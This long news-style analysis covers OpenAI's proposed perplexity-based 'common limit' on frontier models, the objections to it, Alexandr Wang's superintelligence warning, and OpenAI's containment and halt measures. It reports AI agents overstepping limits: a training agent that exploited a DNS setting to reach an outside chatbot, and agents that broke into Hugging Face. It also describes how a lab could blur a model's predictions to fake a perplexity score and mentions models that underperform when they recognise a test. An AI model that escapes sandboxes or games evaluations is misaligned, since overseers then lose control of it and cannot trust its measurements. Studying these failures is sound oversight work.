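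Some of the break could also come from the measurement. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI, has raised the concern that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact, because newer models train with more emphasis on code and OpenAI tests them on code. A model trained on more programs should predict OpenAI's programs better, even if it has improved much less at everything else. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but he notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data.

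Research on training data supports Ord's concern. In September, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tried to separate the gains from better data from those from better model design. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined the training recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 in small models. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient in its use of computing power, against 3.7 times for newer recipes. Patel and Han judged the models on benchmark questions because, they wrote, loss on a fixed dataset can't be compared when the training data differ, which is the kind of comparison OpenAI's chart makes.

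Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark that measures perplexity across 546 areas of English and code, so that researchers would not have to assume that a result in one area carries over to the others. More recently, Ivanov calculated perplexity on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after his models' training data ended. The three measurements correlated strongly, and his main result was nearly the same whichever he used. Code is therefore probably a reasonable stand-in for text in general, though Ivanov did not test OpenAI's models or its codebase.

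The way a model splits text into tokens can distort the average too. In the worked example, suppose a new tokenizer (the software that does the splitting) treated "/ count" as a single token. With the same predictions, the penalties would still add up to 3.22, but dividing by three tokens instead of four would raise the log-perplexity from 0.80 to 1.07. OpenAI switched to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokens were longer and OpenAI made no correction, the chart would understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which would make the earlier trend look too flat and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. The switch could not have caused the 2026 fall itself, because OpenAI made it in 2024.

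More data could separate these explanations. Raschka would like to see the same chart with the computing power used in training on the horizontal axis. This would show whether the loss fell mostly because OpenAI's recent models used far more computing power. If it fell much further than that increase would predict, better methods or better data must have contributed. OpenAI could also run all 13 models on a second body of text, such as recent news or scientific papers, which would answer much of Ord's concern about code.

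### How soon a model could reach the next level

METR's two rates give very different dates for the window that Pachocki described. The remaining fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 0.38 years at the recent rate of 0.156 a year and 2.7 years at the earlier rate of 0.022 a year.

| Yearly fall in log-perplexity | From 0.76 to 0.70 | From 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (after February 2026) | about 5 months | about 6 months |
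| 0.022 (2022 to early 2026) | about 2 years 9 months | about 3 years 8 months |

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because it assumes that one rate holds throughout, and gw's explanation implies that the recent rate will not last. Models also arrive one at a time, so the true curve is a series of steps, and a single large training run could cross the whole window at once.

The starting date also matters. METR plotted release dates, but a base model's loss is fixed when pretraining ends, possibly months before release. The five months would start with the release of a model with a loss of 0.76, and OpenAI's staff could be using its successor well before they ended. OpenAI's unreleased model already has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the company has made part of that progress.

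## The proposal for a common limit on model development

Pachocki published OpenAI's figures to support his proposal for what he calls a common limit, a level of capability that frontier laboratories would agree not to pass until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes that Amodei's call in September for a joint slowdown had left open how to measure the pace. Pachocki proposes starting with log-perplexity, the average penalty a model receives for its predictions of unseen text.

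### How the limit would work

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, a post on LessWrong, quotes the central paragraph of Pachocki's essay. It describes a cycle:

1. Developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements.
2. They also agree on a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.
3. Each developer commits not to cross the limit until the milestone has been reached.
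4. They then set a further limit, with a further milestone.

Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He expects those monitors to work less well as log-perplexity falls, and he expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing or training them. The limit would therefore apply to log-perplexity, whose fall seems to be weakening the monitors.

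Suppose the first limit were 0.70, and a company whose best model scores 0.74 planned a training run that it expected to end at 0.69. It would have to make the run smaller or wait. In the meantime, it could keep using the 0.74 model and improve it with reinforcement learning. Once a new kind of monitor had passed an agreed test, the company could finish the larger run, and the developers would negotiate the next limit, perhaps 0.62.

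These numbers are invented, but log-perplexity suits this kind of planning. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company can also measure it at each checkpoint, so it can learn that a model is about to exceed the limit before training is finished. Many tests of dangerous abilities only become informative after post-training, when the model already exists.

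Pachocki also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models between 0.68 and 0.70, where he expects further transformative abilities. They would follow shared transparency standards and red-team the safety cases, which means trying to break the argument that a model is safe enough. He wants this in place by the time such models are first used. If that includes use inside the company, the work would have to begin well before a public release.

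*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls for a 'Stopping Point' on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Pachocki said rival laboratories "must establish a stopping point" in an interview published by MIT Technology Review on 7 December. The essay proposes a series of conditional stops, though the quotation sounds like a call for a permanent ceiling when read out of context. A laboratory that met every milestone could in principle continue indefinitely.

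### What Pachocki left open

Pachocki did not set a cutoff or say that the first limit should fall within the window he described. He also did not name the "other measurements." If the aim is to have better monitoring before the new abilities appear, the limit should probably be somewhat above 0.70.

The proposal also has no start date. If log-perplexity kept falling at its 2026 rate, a model could go from 0.76 to 0.70 in about five months, and OpenAI already has an internal model that scores better than any it has released. If negotiations took a year, a developer could already have passed the limit by the time it was agreed.

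Pachocki also did not explain who would check the measurements, what would happen to a company that crossed the limit, or who would decide that a milestone had been reached. The last question may be the hardest, because a company waiting to start a large training run has a strong reason to conclude that its new monitor works. Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher who commented on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone knows, or will soon learn, how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, even if it is. If he is right, a demanding milestone could turn the first limit into a long halt, and companies would be tempted to accept an easier milestone.

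Verification looks easier, because frontier laboratories have begun to give outsiders access. An embedded assessor could run the measurement on internal-only models, which outsiders cannot otherwise examine. But the assessor would have to be there whenever a large model was training, so a stay like Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI would not be enough.

Davidmanheim reports that three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, responded to early criticism by saying that the company wasn't making a specific proposal. So the gaps seem deliberate. That is reasonable for an essay meant to start a discussion, but it means there is not yet a limit for anyone to follow.

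### Why he wants companies to slow down together

According to Faisal, Pachocki said in the interview that his greatest concern is an AI arms race. He worried that unchecked development could produce systems that are generally smarter than people and that people cannot really control.

Pachocki believes laboratories want to slow down, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race and Proposes Industry Slowdown* (2026). But a company that slows alone risks handing control of the technology's future to one that doesn't. He therefore wants companies to coordinate at home and abroad.

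How much enforcement a common limit needs depends on what the companies want. If two companies would each rather slow down together than race, and would race only for fear that the other will, then a shared limit and a trustworthy way to check it might be enough, because neither gains by cheating. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If each would most like to race while the other holds back, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Checking alone doesn't solve that, because a company that expects to gain from crossing the limit may do so openly unless it faces a penalty.

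Pachocki describes his competitors as being in an assurance game, in which each would slow down if it trusted the others to do the same. He may be right about the people he talks to, but the companies also have investors, and the first company to exceed the limit could earn a great deal. Without penalties, the proposal depends on companies still wanting to slow down when they could profit from breaking the limit.

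Kaplan reads the proposal as one that each laboratory could carry out individually by committing not to cross the limits. Parallel pledges would be easier to arrange than a joint contract. Amodei had warned in September that some forms of coordination between companies are legally challenging and need government support. But a company could easily withdraw its own pledge.

### Different ways of splitting text into tokens

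OpenAI and Anthropic split text into tokens differently, so comparing their scores directly is misleading. Davidmanheim says Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers the average penalty per token and makes its models look closer to any fixed limit than they are.

For example, two models might predict the same 1,000-byte passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 200. A byte is a fixed unit of computer storage, enough to hold one ordinary English letter.

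| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Total penalty for the passage | 200 | 200 |
| Number of tokens | 250 | 350 |
| Average penalty per token (log-perplexity) | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Average penalty per byte | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With a limit of 0.70 per token, the company behind model A could continue development, while the company behind model B would already be past the limit. Yet the models predict the passage equally well. Model B's average is lower only because its total is spread over more tokens.

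Dividing the penalty by bytes instead of tokens removes the difference, because the passage has 1,000 bytes no matter how a model splits it into tokens. A limit of 0.70 per token for model A allows a total penalty of 175 on this passage, or 0.175 per byte. For model B, the same limit would be 0.50 per token.

The OpenAI employees answered that such an adjustment isn't hard. They are right, since Ivanov made his scores independent of the tokenizer before comparing 19 downloadable models. Davidmanheim still objects that people who want a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave others to explain why it needs adjusting to be fair. That is a reasonable criticism of a first draft, but a weak reason to reject the measure.

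Measuring per byte does not settle which text to test on. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own code, so a per-byte comparison would reflect the difficulty of each company's test as well as the quality of its model. A neatly written codebase full of repeated patterns is easier to predict than a messy one. A model may also do better on its own company's code if it has trained on similar programs.

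The companies could agree on a common text, but each could then train on it, deliberately or by accident. It would be safer for an independent organisation to keep the text secret, replace it regularly and run the test inside each laboratory. The text should cover more than code, because a limit on general ability shouldn't depend on how well a model predicts one kind of writing.

Mowshowitz, in his post on Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks it is fine if companies' numbers can't be compared at first, because the path within each family of models matters most. Tracking each family separately is enough to observe an acceleration, but it is less useful for setting a common limit. Developers could agree that nobody's next model may score more than, say, 0.05 below its current best. But this would keep a weaker company from catching up with the leader, even though the weaker company's next model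 might pose less danger than the leader's.

### Progress after pretraining

A limit on log-perplexity would restrict pretraining and leave later improvements alone. Kaplan illustrates the problem with models from both companies. The Japanese news site oaoage (2026) lists some of his figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
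| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

The three Claude models gained ten points with almost no change in loss. The OpenAI pair is a bigger problem for the proposal, because GPT-4.5 has a better loss than o3 but a lower capability score. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

According to Raschka, pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around it lets it apply the knowledge. Holding pretraining steady does not stop companies from improving post-training and the software.

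Pachocki argues that new and surprising abilities mainly come from better compression, which log-perplexity measures. He also expects the measure to work no matter how far laboratories automate their research. Even if he is right about surprises, a steady rise in familiar abilities such as hacking could also be dangerous.

Ivanov estimates that progress is about half as fast at a fixed perplexity. At that rate, two years at the limit would bring about 14 points of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of 27. He concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, if his results apply to the leading closed models, which he says is far from certain. He doesn't think this defeats the proposal, because halving the pace would be better than doing nothing and may even be the right amount.

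The actual slowdown could be smaller. Ivanov's figures come from a period when companies could improve both pretraining and post-training. Under a cap, they would presumably move researchers and computing power into post-training, which would speed up progress there. According to oaoage, Kaplan adds that this shift could be dangerous. Faulty grading can teach a model to cheat, so a limit that pushed laboratories to do more reinforcement learning without better grading might make misalignment more likely at the same level of ability.

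Rules that target one stage of AI development can become outdated. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned in January 2025 that lawmakers in several jurisdictions were assuming that larger pretraining runs are the path to more advanced AI, just as companies were turning to reasoning. Since then, pretraining has sped up again. A rule that covered only pretraining would have missed the developments of 2024, and one that covered only reasoning would have missed much of what happened in 2026. This is a good argument for making Pachocki's "other measurements" a firm part of the limit.

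### Limits on computing power and on research

Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power. His second choice is to require delays before companies deploy new models. He objects to any limit on the capability of models because laboratories would keep accumulating better algorithms while they waited. Capability could then jump when the limit rose or when a competitor outside the agreement stole the methods. He expects theft by China would probably end the slowdown suddenly.

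A weakness of Pachocki's cycle is that a company could spend a year below the limit finding ways to train a far better model, then start training as soon as the milestone was met. Smaller steps between limits would reduce the jump, but wouldn't stop the research from accumulating.

A cap on computing power has the opposite weakness, since it does not account for more efficient training. If a company learned to train the same model with half the computation, a fixed cap would allow it to train a considerably stronger one, an improvement that a perplexity limit would register. Mowshowitz quotes Tenobrus, a METR employee speaking personally, who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for a limit than computing power alone because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

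A cap on computing power is probably easier to verify, since large data centres are hard to hide, and it would also slow research that depends on large experiments. Perplexity more closely measures what a model can do. Pachocki's proposal does not rule out using both caps.

### How a company could game the measure

Companies currently want the lowest loss they can get, which is a reason to trust past loss figures. Under a limit, a laboratory close to the threshold would instead want its model to score badly on the test while working well everywhere else.

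Stein-Perlman thinks it would be easy to make a capable model score badly on perplexity. Ivanov gives a deliberately silly example, a model that never outputs the letter Z. If the model assigns zero probability to a Z that appears in the test, its perplexity is infinite, even though it can be arbitrarily capable.

A more sensible trick would be to blur the predictions. Suppose an engineer makes a model spread 10% of its probability evenly over its whole vocabulary and scales its own predictions down to the remaining 90%. Almost every penalty then rises by about 0.105, which is −ln 0.9. A log-perplexity of 0.68 becomes about 0.78, which is above a limit of 0.70. But the model still ranks the possible tokens in the same order, so if it always picks the most likely token, it will write the same text. The engineer can remove the blur after the test.

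An assessor who could inspect the model's full predictions would probably catch this, because every unlikely token would have the same minimum probability. Changes to the training data would be harder to detect. Raschka mentions that laboratories work out how much code to include in pretraining. A company that included less would score worse on a code test, and could teach the model more programming in post-training. It could also claim, perhaps truthfully, that it changed the mixture for another reason. Kaplan raises a related concern that how a company trains a model and formats the test can change the score.

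Davidmanheim agrees that sabotaging the score on a known dataset would be trivial, but he thinks perplexity after pretraining is harder to game than most plausible alternatives. Pachocki similarly says that ordinary benchmarks are open to interpretation and can be gamed, according to Newsroom America. Reversed incentives are a problem for benchmarks too, because a company could train a model to fail selected questions, or a model that recognised the test could underperform on its own.

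Both sides are partly right. A self-reported score would be a poor basis for a limit that costs companies money. A score would be much harder to fake if outsiders measured it on secret and varied text, with access to the model and its training records. How hard the limit is to game therefore depends mostly on how scores are verified, which Pachocki left open.

### What perplexity leaves out about behaviour

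In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O’Shei (2026) accepts that laboratories should have to demonstrate control before they go further, but thinks Pachocki chose the wrong measure. He writes that perplexity "cannot tell you what an agent will do when handed an API key", a credential that gives software access to a service. He would rather use isolated environments to test whether agents complete tasks safely and stay within their permissions.

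The July attack supports him. OpenAI expects new abilities when it enters the window below 0.70, so the agents that broke into Hugging Face presumably ran on models that had not reached it. A secure sandbox would have stopped those agents, but a common limit at 0.70 would not have.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity doesn't always favour the more accurate model, because it also depends on confidence. For example, on ten questions with two possible answers each, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 60% every time gets all ten right and has a log-perplexity of 0.51. A model that gives the right answer 99% on nine questions and 40% on the tenth gets one wrong, but has a better log-perplexity of 0.10. Such reversals probably matter less on large and varied texts, since perplexity and release date together predicted benchmark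 scores well in Ivanov's sample.

The proposal includes Pachocki's reply to O’Shei. Developers have to stop at the limit, and the milestone and the safety cases determine whether they may continue. If something else detects dangerous behaviour, perplexity only needs to fall roughly in step with growth in the abilities that make misbehaviour more harmful or harder to see.

He also has a good reason to want a general measure. He admits that he cannot say which abilities the next window will bring, and writes that developers "may not be testing for them today". A test for hacking can't reveal an unexpected ability in another area. Tests of specific abilities are also becoming less reliable. In a 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly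 and getting harder to measure.

Two further problems with O'Shei's tests in isolated environments are that some models can recognise that they are being tested, and that OpenAI's isolated environment failed in July. But companies still need such tests, because a model can be above any perplexity limit and still be dangerous. Companies would do better to use the common limit in addition to secure testing, not as a reason to relax that testing.

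### How other companies and researchers responded

Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. He hoped the field could agree on common limits, which he said would be "very wise". He also suggested that discussing perplexity would serve the White House Accord, whose signatories had agreed to develop safety standards. The accord gives the companies an existing forum, though it doesn't require a limit.

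Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes. The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish their figures. He complained that Anthropic had said it preferred capability tests but had not named a concrete alternative.

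Amodei welcomed OpenAI's disclosure as a step towards a way to measure capabilities, and Kaplan replied at length on 4 December. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to the company's latest internal models and includes Mythos Preview. Readers can compare only the curve's shape with OpenAI's, so they cannot tell from it which company is ahead.

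Faisal summarizes Kaplan as saying that OpenAI's brake would not work, but Kaplan's own wording is milder. He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, said he was eager to collaborate on shared measures, and described the drawbacks of loss as problems that "a complete pacing regime would need to mitigate". His main aim is to prevent recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he thinks loss alone is too narrow for that.

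Kaplan wants several measures used together. According to oaoage, they would cover a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. This largely answers Mowshowitz's complaint and fills in what Pachocki's proposal had left as "other measurements".

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how much of AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how a company allocates its computing power. Anthropic published a snapshot of its own numbers and wants embedded evaluators to monitor such measures. A rise in the share of research done by AI could be an early sign of recursive self-improvement, visible before a stronger model exists. Tracking that share partly addresses Stein-Perlman's objection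 that limits on models ignore research.

The two companies would still have to agree on how to combine the measures. If a developer had to stop only when every measure crossed its threshold, it could keep going by holding one measure down. If crossing any one threshold were enough, a developer could not avoid the limit by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because the capability score would eventually cross its threshold. This stricter rule would be harder to game, since a company would have to manipulate all the measures at once. But it would also stop development more often, including on false alarms, so companies would probably argue harder over each threshold.

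Reports of the responses up to 7 December do not mention any company agreeing to a specific limit. OpenAI has not committed to stopping at any particular score.

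## Alexandr Wang's warning about superintelligence

On 22 November, the day Pachocki proposed his common limit, Alexandr Wang posted an essay on X called "Superintelligence is Arriving". Wang is Meta's chief AI officer and leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the company's most capable models. He warned that people may soon be unable to control AI and that the whole industry will probably have to change course. *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a count of more than 8 million views for the essay in its first half day.

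### The Riemann hypothesis and Wang's argument

Two days earlier, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers.

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, instead of an ordinary paper. Independent mathematicians ran several checkers on it the next day and found all the steps valid. The proof had already passed these checks when Wang posted, although Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, still called it unchecked a day later.

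Wang called the proof "the absolute pinnacle of intellectual accomplishment" and the atomic bomb "a homework problem" by comparison. The most detailed account of what he concluded from it is by Kanchwala (2026), in *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'*. In outline, Wang argues that:

1. Models began acing the AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, in December 2024. They have since nearly solved coding and gained powerful hacking and agent skills.
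2. Intelligence is therefore no longer what keeps AI from greatly surpassing people in every field. The remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".
3. AI research is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis, so models will be able to automate it and become "clearly superhuman" at improving themselves.
4. They will also speed up research in biology, weapons and economics, and nearly every field could move faster than people can understand or monitor.

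The third step is the weakest, because a problem can be intellectually easier than the Riemann hypothesis and still take a long time. In Wang's own example, the physicists who designed the atomic bomb also needed enormous factories to produce its material. AI researchers similarly need computing power and time to run experiments, and Wang lists experimentation among the remaining gaps. OpenAI had released an AI solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, another famous open question, in September, but a month later its agents, working unaided, still failed more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks. The agents had improved quickly since March, so Wang may be right about the direction of progress but too confident about how little work remains.

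Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a better reason to connect the proof with AI research. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Much of AI research fits that description. Log-perplexity, for example, is a number that an AI system could try thousands of ways to lower. Whether a model would deceive its developers is much harder to test. If Yudkowsky is right, AI could speed up capability research well before it speeds up alignment research by as much.

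### Why people might lose control

Wang finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence a thousand times smarter and more capable than they are in every field. This is more an appeal to intuition than an argument, because he does not describe how control would fail. His best support is the speed of change. He points out that mathematicians have not fully digested the Riemann proof, which he attributes partly to "an alien mind that we don't understand". Pachocki had titled his September essay "An Alien Mind".

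Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that people can barely read the proof, yet the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared "full confidence" in it. People can therefore verify a mathematical result they don't understand, because a computer can check each step against fixed rules. But nobody has a comparable way to check whether an AI's successor will behave well.

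Some of the difficulty was also deliberate. Alpöge admitted that he had made the proof extremely long because he found big numbers funny. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The original length therefore made the argument seem further beyond human understanding than it was. Still, Anthropic relied on the same AI to shorten it, and people who want to supervise faster research may often have to do the same.

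Wang warned about *unconstrained* self-improvement, which is narrower than some of the headlines suggest. A laboratory that let AI design new models, but had people test and approve each one before it could design the next, would be constraining the process. Wang did not say what constraints would be enough. Pachocki's milestones are an attempt to answer that question.

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agrees with pessimists that the proof means very advanced AI is close, but doesn't think it should make people expect a worse outcome. He thinks it was lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act autonomously across the real world. He adds that there has been no "sharp left turn", the feared scenario in which a model's abilities extend to many new situations but its alignment does not.

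His point about the order of events is reasonable, but the summer's incidents weaken it by showing that an AI system can do serious damage without broad autonomy. OpenAI's agents were able to break into Hugging Face even though they could not run a company or a laboratory on their own.

### Wang's objection to a "handover"

Wang also criticised what he called "a particular form of lazy thinking" in the AI industry, the view that artificial superintelligence (ASI) is inevitable and that the only remaining problem is to build it safely. The News International's *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (2026) wrongly presented this view as Wang's own.

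Wang thinks more is at stake than safety, and wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". This is a different concern from loss of control. Suppose a government used a perfectly obedient AI system to plan its budget. Officials might approve its plans every year because they were better than anything people could write, until nobody left in the ministry could judge them. People would no longer really be deciding, and better alignment alone would not prevent that. Wang wants technology that gives "all humans" more agency, and says he strongly believes it is possible.

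He does not explain how to get there. Mowshowitz (2026), discussing the wider debate in *AI #197* on 3 December, was glad that many people had opposed handing the future to AI. But he thought very strong forces would push towards a handover once superintelligence existed, and that every known alternative looked even worse in some way. "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan," he wrote. The criticism applies to Wang's post, since a company that refuses to delegate decisions could lose to one that delegates them to a faster and more capable AI.

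### What he asks for

Wang's requests are general. *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Sunil, 2026) quotes him as saying that the industry must make progress in "the extremely urgent areas of safety, alignment and security" and start working out "how we progress thoughtfully". He also thinks a good future "likely involves the whole industry taking meaningfully different actions" from its "default path".

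Wang does not define the default path, but he presumably means the current race to build more capable models and let them automate more of the research. Kanchwala notes that Wang also does not say whether Meta is on that path, which makes the request hard to apply even to his own company.

The detailed accounts of the post mention no limit on models, no safety test, no deadline and no new commitment by Meta. Wang says that how humanity acts "over the next year" will have great consequences, but he doesn't say what anyone must finish by then. Faisal (2026), in *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving*, notes that he doesn't call for a halt either. Once someone had set a number for Pachocki's limit, an outsider could check whether a company had crossed it, but could not check whether the company had progressed thoughtfully.

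Some paraphrases are firmer than the post itself. The New Indian Express' *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (2026) reported that Wang had called for "a fundamental rethink" of how the industry develops advanced systems. The same report quotes him as saying that people should be "thoughtful about the future we want and how we get there". "A controlled approach" also appears to be a paraphrase, since it is not in the published quotations from the post.

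### Reactions from politicians and commentators

Politicians drew a more specific conclusion than Wang had. According to Faisal, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, shared the post within hours and wrote that Congress must pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. She was already sponsoring a bill to do so. Senator Cory Booker also wanted Congress to "rein in the race to recursive self-improvement", a narrower aim that was closer to what Wang had described.

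Wang's premises give Ansari some support. If people could not control a superintelligence, and if building one is not inevitable, a ban is an obvious option. But Wang also believes that the technology can give people more power over their lives, so he would presumably want to constrain its development rather than end it. The post is compatible with both positions because Wang never says which actions he has in mind.

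Commentators on both the left and the right shared the alarm. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former speechwriter, called the situation "madness", with an expletive, and wanted elected officials to do everything possible to stop AI labs from handing control to machines. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly listed similar warnings from Anthropic, a former head of alignment at OpenAI and Elon Musk, and asked how many more it would take to get an "all-hands-on-deck reaction". Andrew Yang, the entrepreneur and former presidential candidate, called an AI takeover of many fields "the path of least resistance" and said the time to change course was now.

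Neither Lichtenberg nor Giella quotes a direct reply from another frontier laboratory. Giella does include a post Musk wrote the same day about a SpaceX landing, in which he said SpaceX would use "a lot of SI", or superintelligence, in the future. The post did not address Wang's argument.

### Wang's reply and Meta's record

Wang replied to Favreau soon afterwards. "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable," he wrote, adding that his warning was not unique and that he was proud of the safety work he and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had done. He said Meta was investing more in safety every day and had "rigorous processes" to make sure every step was safe. As examples, he said that Meta had delayed the launch of its Muse models by months, which Faisal attributed to safety concerns, and that Zuckerberg had called on all laboratories, including Meta's, to use "the vast majority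 of compute" for serving people and customers instead of recursive self-improvement.

The delay is the better evidence of the two, because it presumably set Meta back against its competitors. It also came before the post, so it shows what Meta had been willing to do but does not commit the company to anything further.

Zuckerberg's call is the closest thing to a limit in anything Wang wrote, but it is weak. It gives no percentage, and if "the vast majority" meant 90%, the remaining tenth of Meta's computing power would still be very large. *Muse Wonder* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an interview with Zuckerberg and Wang, puts the company's AI infrastructure at more than five gigawatts, so a tenth would be about 500 megawatts. That would double if Meta doubled its infrastructure and kept the same percentage. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as serving customers, since a better coding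 model is a product that Meta's researchers can also use to build the next model.

Meta spent the autumn expanding. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that Meta launched the Muse app, a personal AI agent, in the United States on 8 September, and that users downloaded it more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks. On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder, the first model from Wang's laboratory that the company calls frontier-class. By then Meta expected its capital spending in 2026 to be nearly double the $72.2 billion it spent in 2025. It has raised the bottom of its forecast in every quarterly report this year, from $115 billion in January to $135 billion in October, and the top is $145 billion. Much of this spending is on AI infrastructure.

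Sunil reports that Zuckerberg also rejected Amodei's September call for a global slowdown, one of the more obvious ways to leave the default path. In Meta's August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg proposed distributing superintelligence widely and letting each person direct it. His main worry in it was that a few institutions could end up with too much power. Wang's hope that all people will have more agency fits that essay well, but his warning does not. If people cannot control something a thousand times more capable than they are, giving everyone access to it does not solve the problem.

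Wang may well believe what he wrote, although a company that sells AI can benefit when people think AI is extraordinarily powerful. The post would be an odd advertisement for Meta, because his main evidence was a competitor's achievement. He must also have known that a warning from someone in his position would help people who want to restrict his work. He could believe the warning and still lack the authority or the desire to slow Meta down alone, and he did say that the *whole* industry would have to act differently.

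Zuckerberg also signed the White House Accord, so Meta has publicly accepted that an outside auditor should check its controls. An auditor could test Wang's claim about rigorous processes by examining the hack that Meta disclosed in August, which one of its models carried out. Meta could also publish the share of its computing power it uses for automated AI research, which would show whether it follows Zuckerberg's advice to the rest of the industry.

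## How OpenAI's voluntary steps bear on the legal case

Wang's warning will matter little in San Francisco Superior Court because California has to prove what OpenAI did. OpenAI's own reforms matter more. A judge could decide that they make a court order unnecessary, but California could also use them as new evidence and hold the company to its new promises. No reported filing or named lawyer has yet applied the legal rules to these reforms, so how the rules apply has to be inferred.

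### The rules OpenAI published two days after the suit

On 18 November, two days after Bonta sued, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a detailed account of how it controls its most capable models from training to public release. Several of the measures in it predate the suit.

According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company relies on four kinds of protection: alignment, limits on what a model can reach, software that blocks dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring backed by people who can step in. If one fails, another should prevent the harm or at least alert somebody. The mix changes as a model moves through three stages:

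- **Research.** OpenAI trains the model without an internet connection, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits its permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out.
- **Internal use.** Employees use the model outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack, its source code and its infrastructure. OpenAI first tests the model's alignment and how easily monitors can detect its misbehaviour, and then depends on both much more heavily.
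- **Public release.** OpenAI runs more safety tests, and outsiders test the most capable models. After release, staff and AI agents look for misuse across accounts.

A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported. An internal Safety Advisory Group can check these decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

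OpenAI also described a central halt system, which its *Safety* news page dates to 9 November, a week before the suit. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and output also stops if the system itself goes down.

The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop the model, and that decision can take much longer. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took another two and a half hours to stop the job, 日本時事新聞 reported. A faster switch alone would have saved almost none of that time. OpenAI's more useful change is that its system now pauses the work automatically when monitors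 detect that a research model has reached the internet.

### How the reforms compare with the four alleged failings

| Alleged failing | What OpenAI has volunteered | What remains unmet |
|---|---|---|
| Weak safeguards | Training without internet access, more barriers, a central halt system | Independent evidence that the barriers hold |
| Poor monitoring | Monitoring of all internal use involving tools, with automatic pauses in research | Independent evidence of how much the monitors miss, and reliably fast responses |
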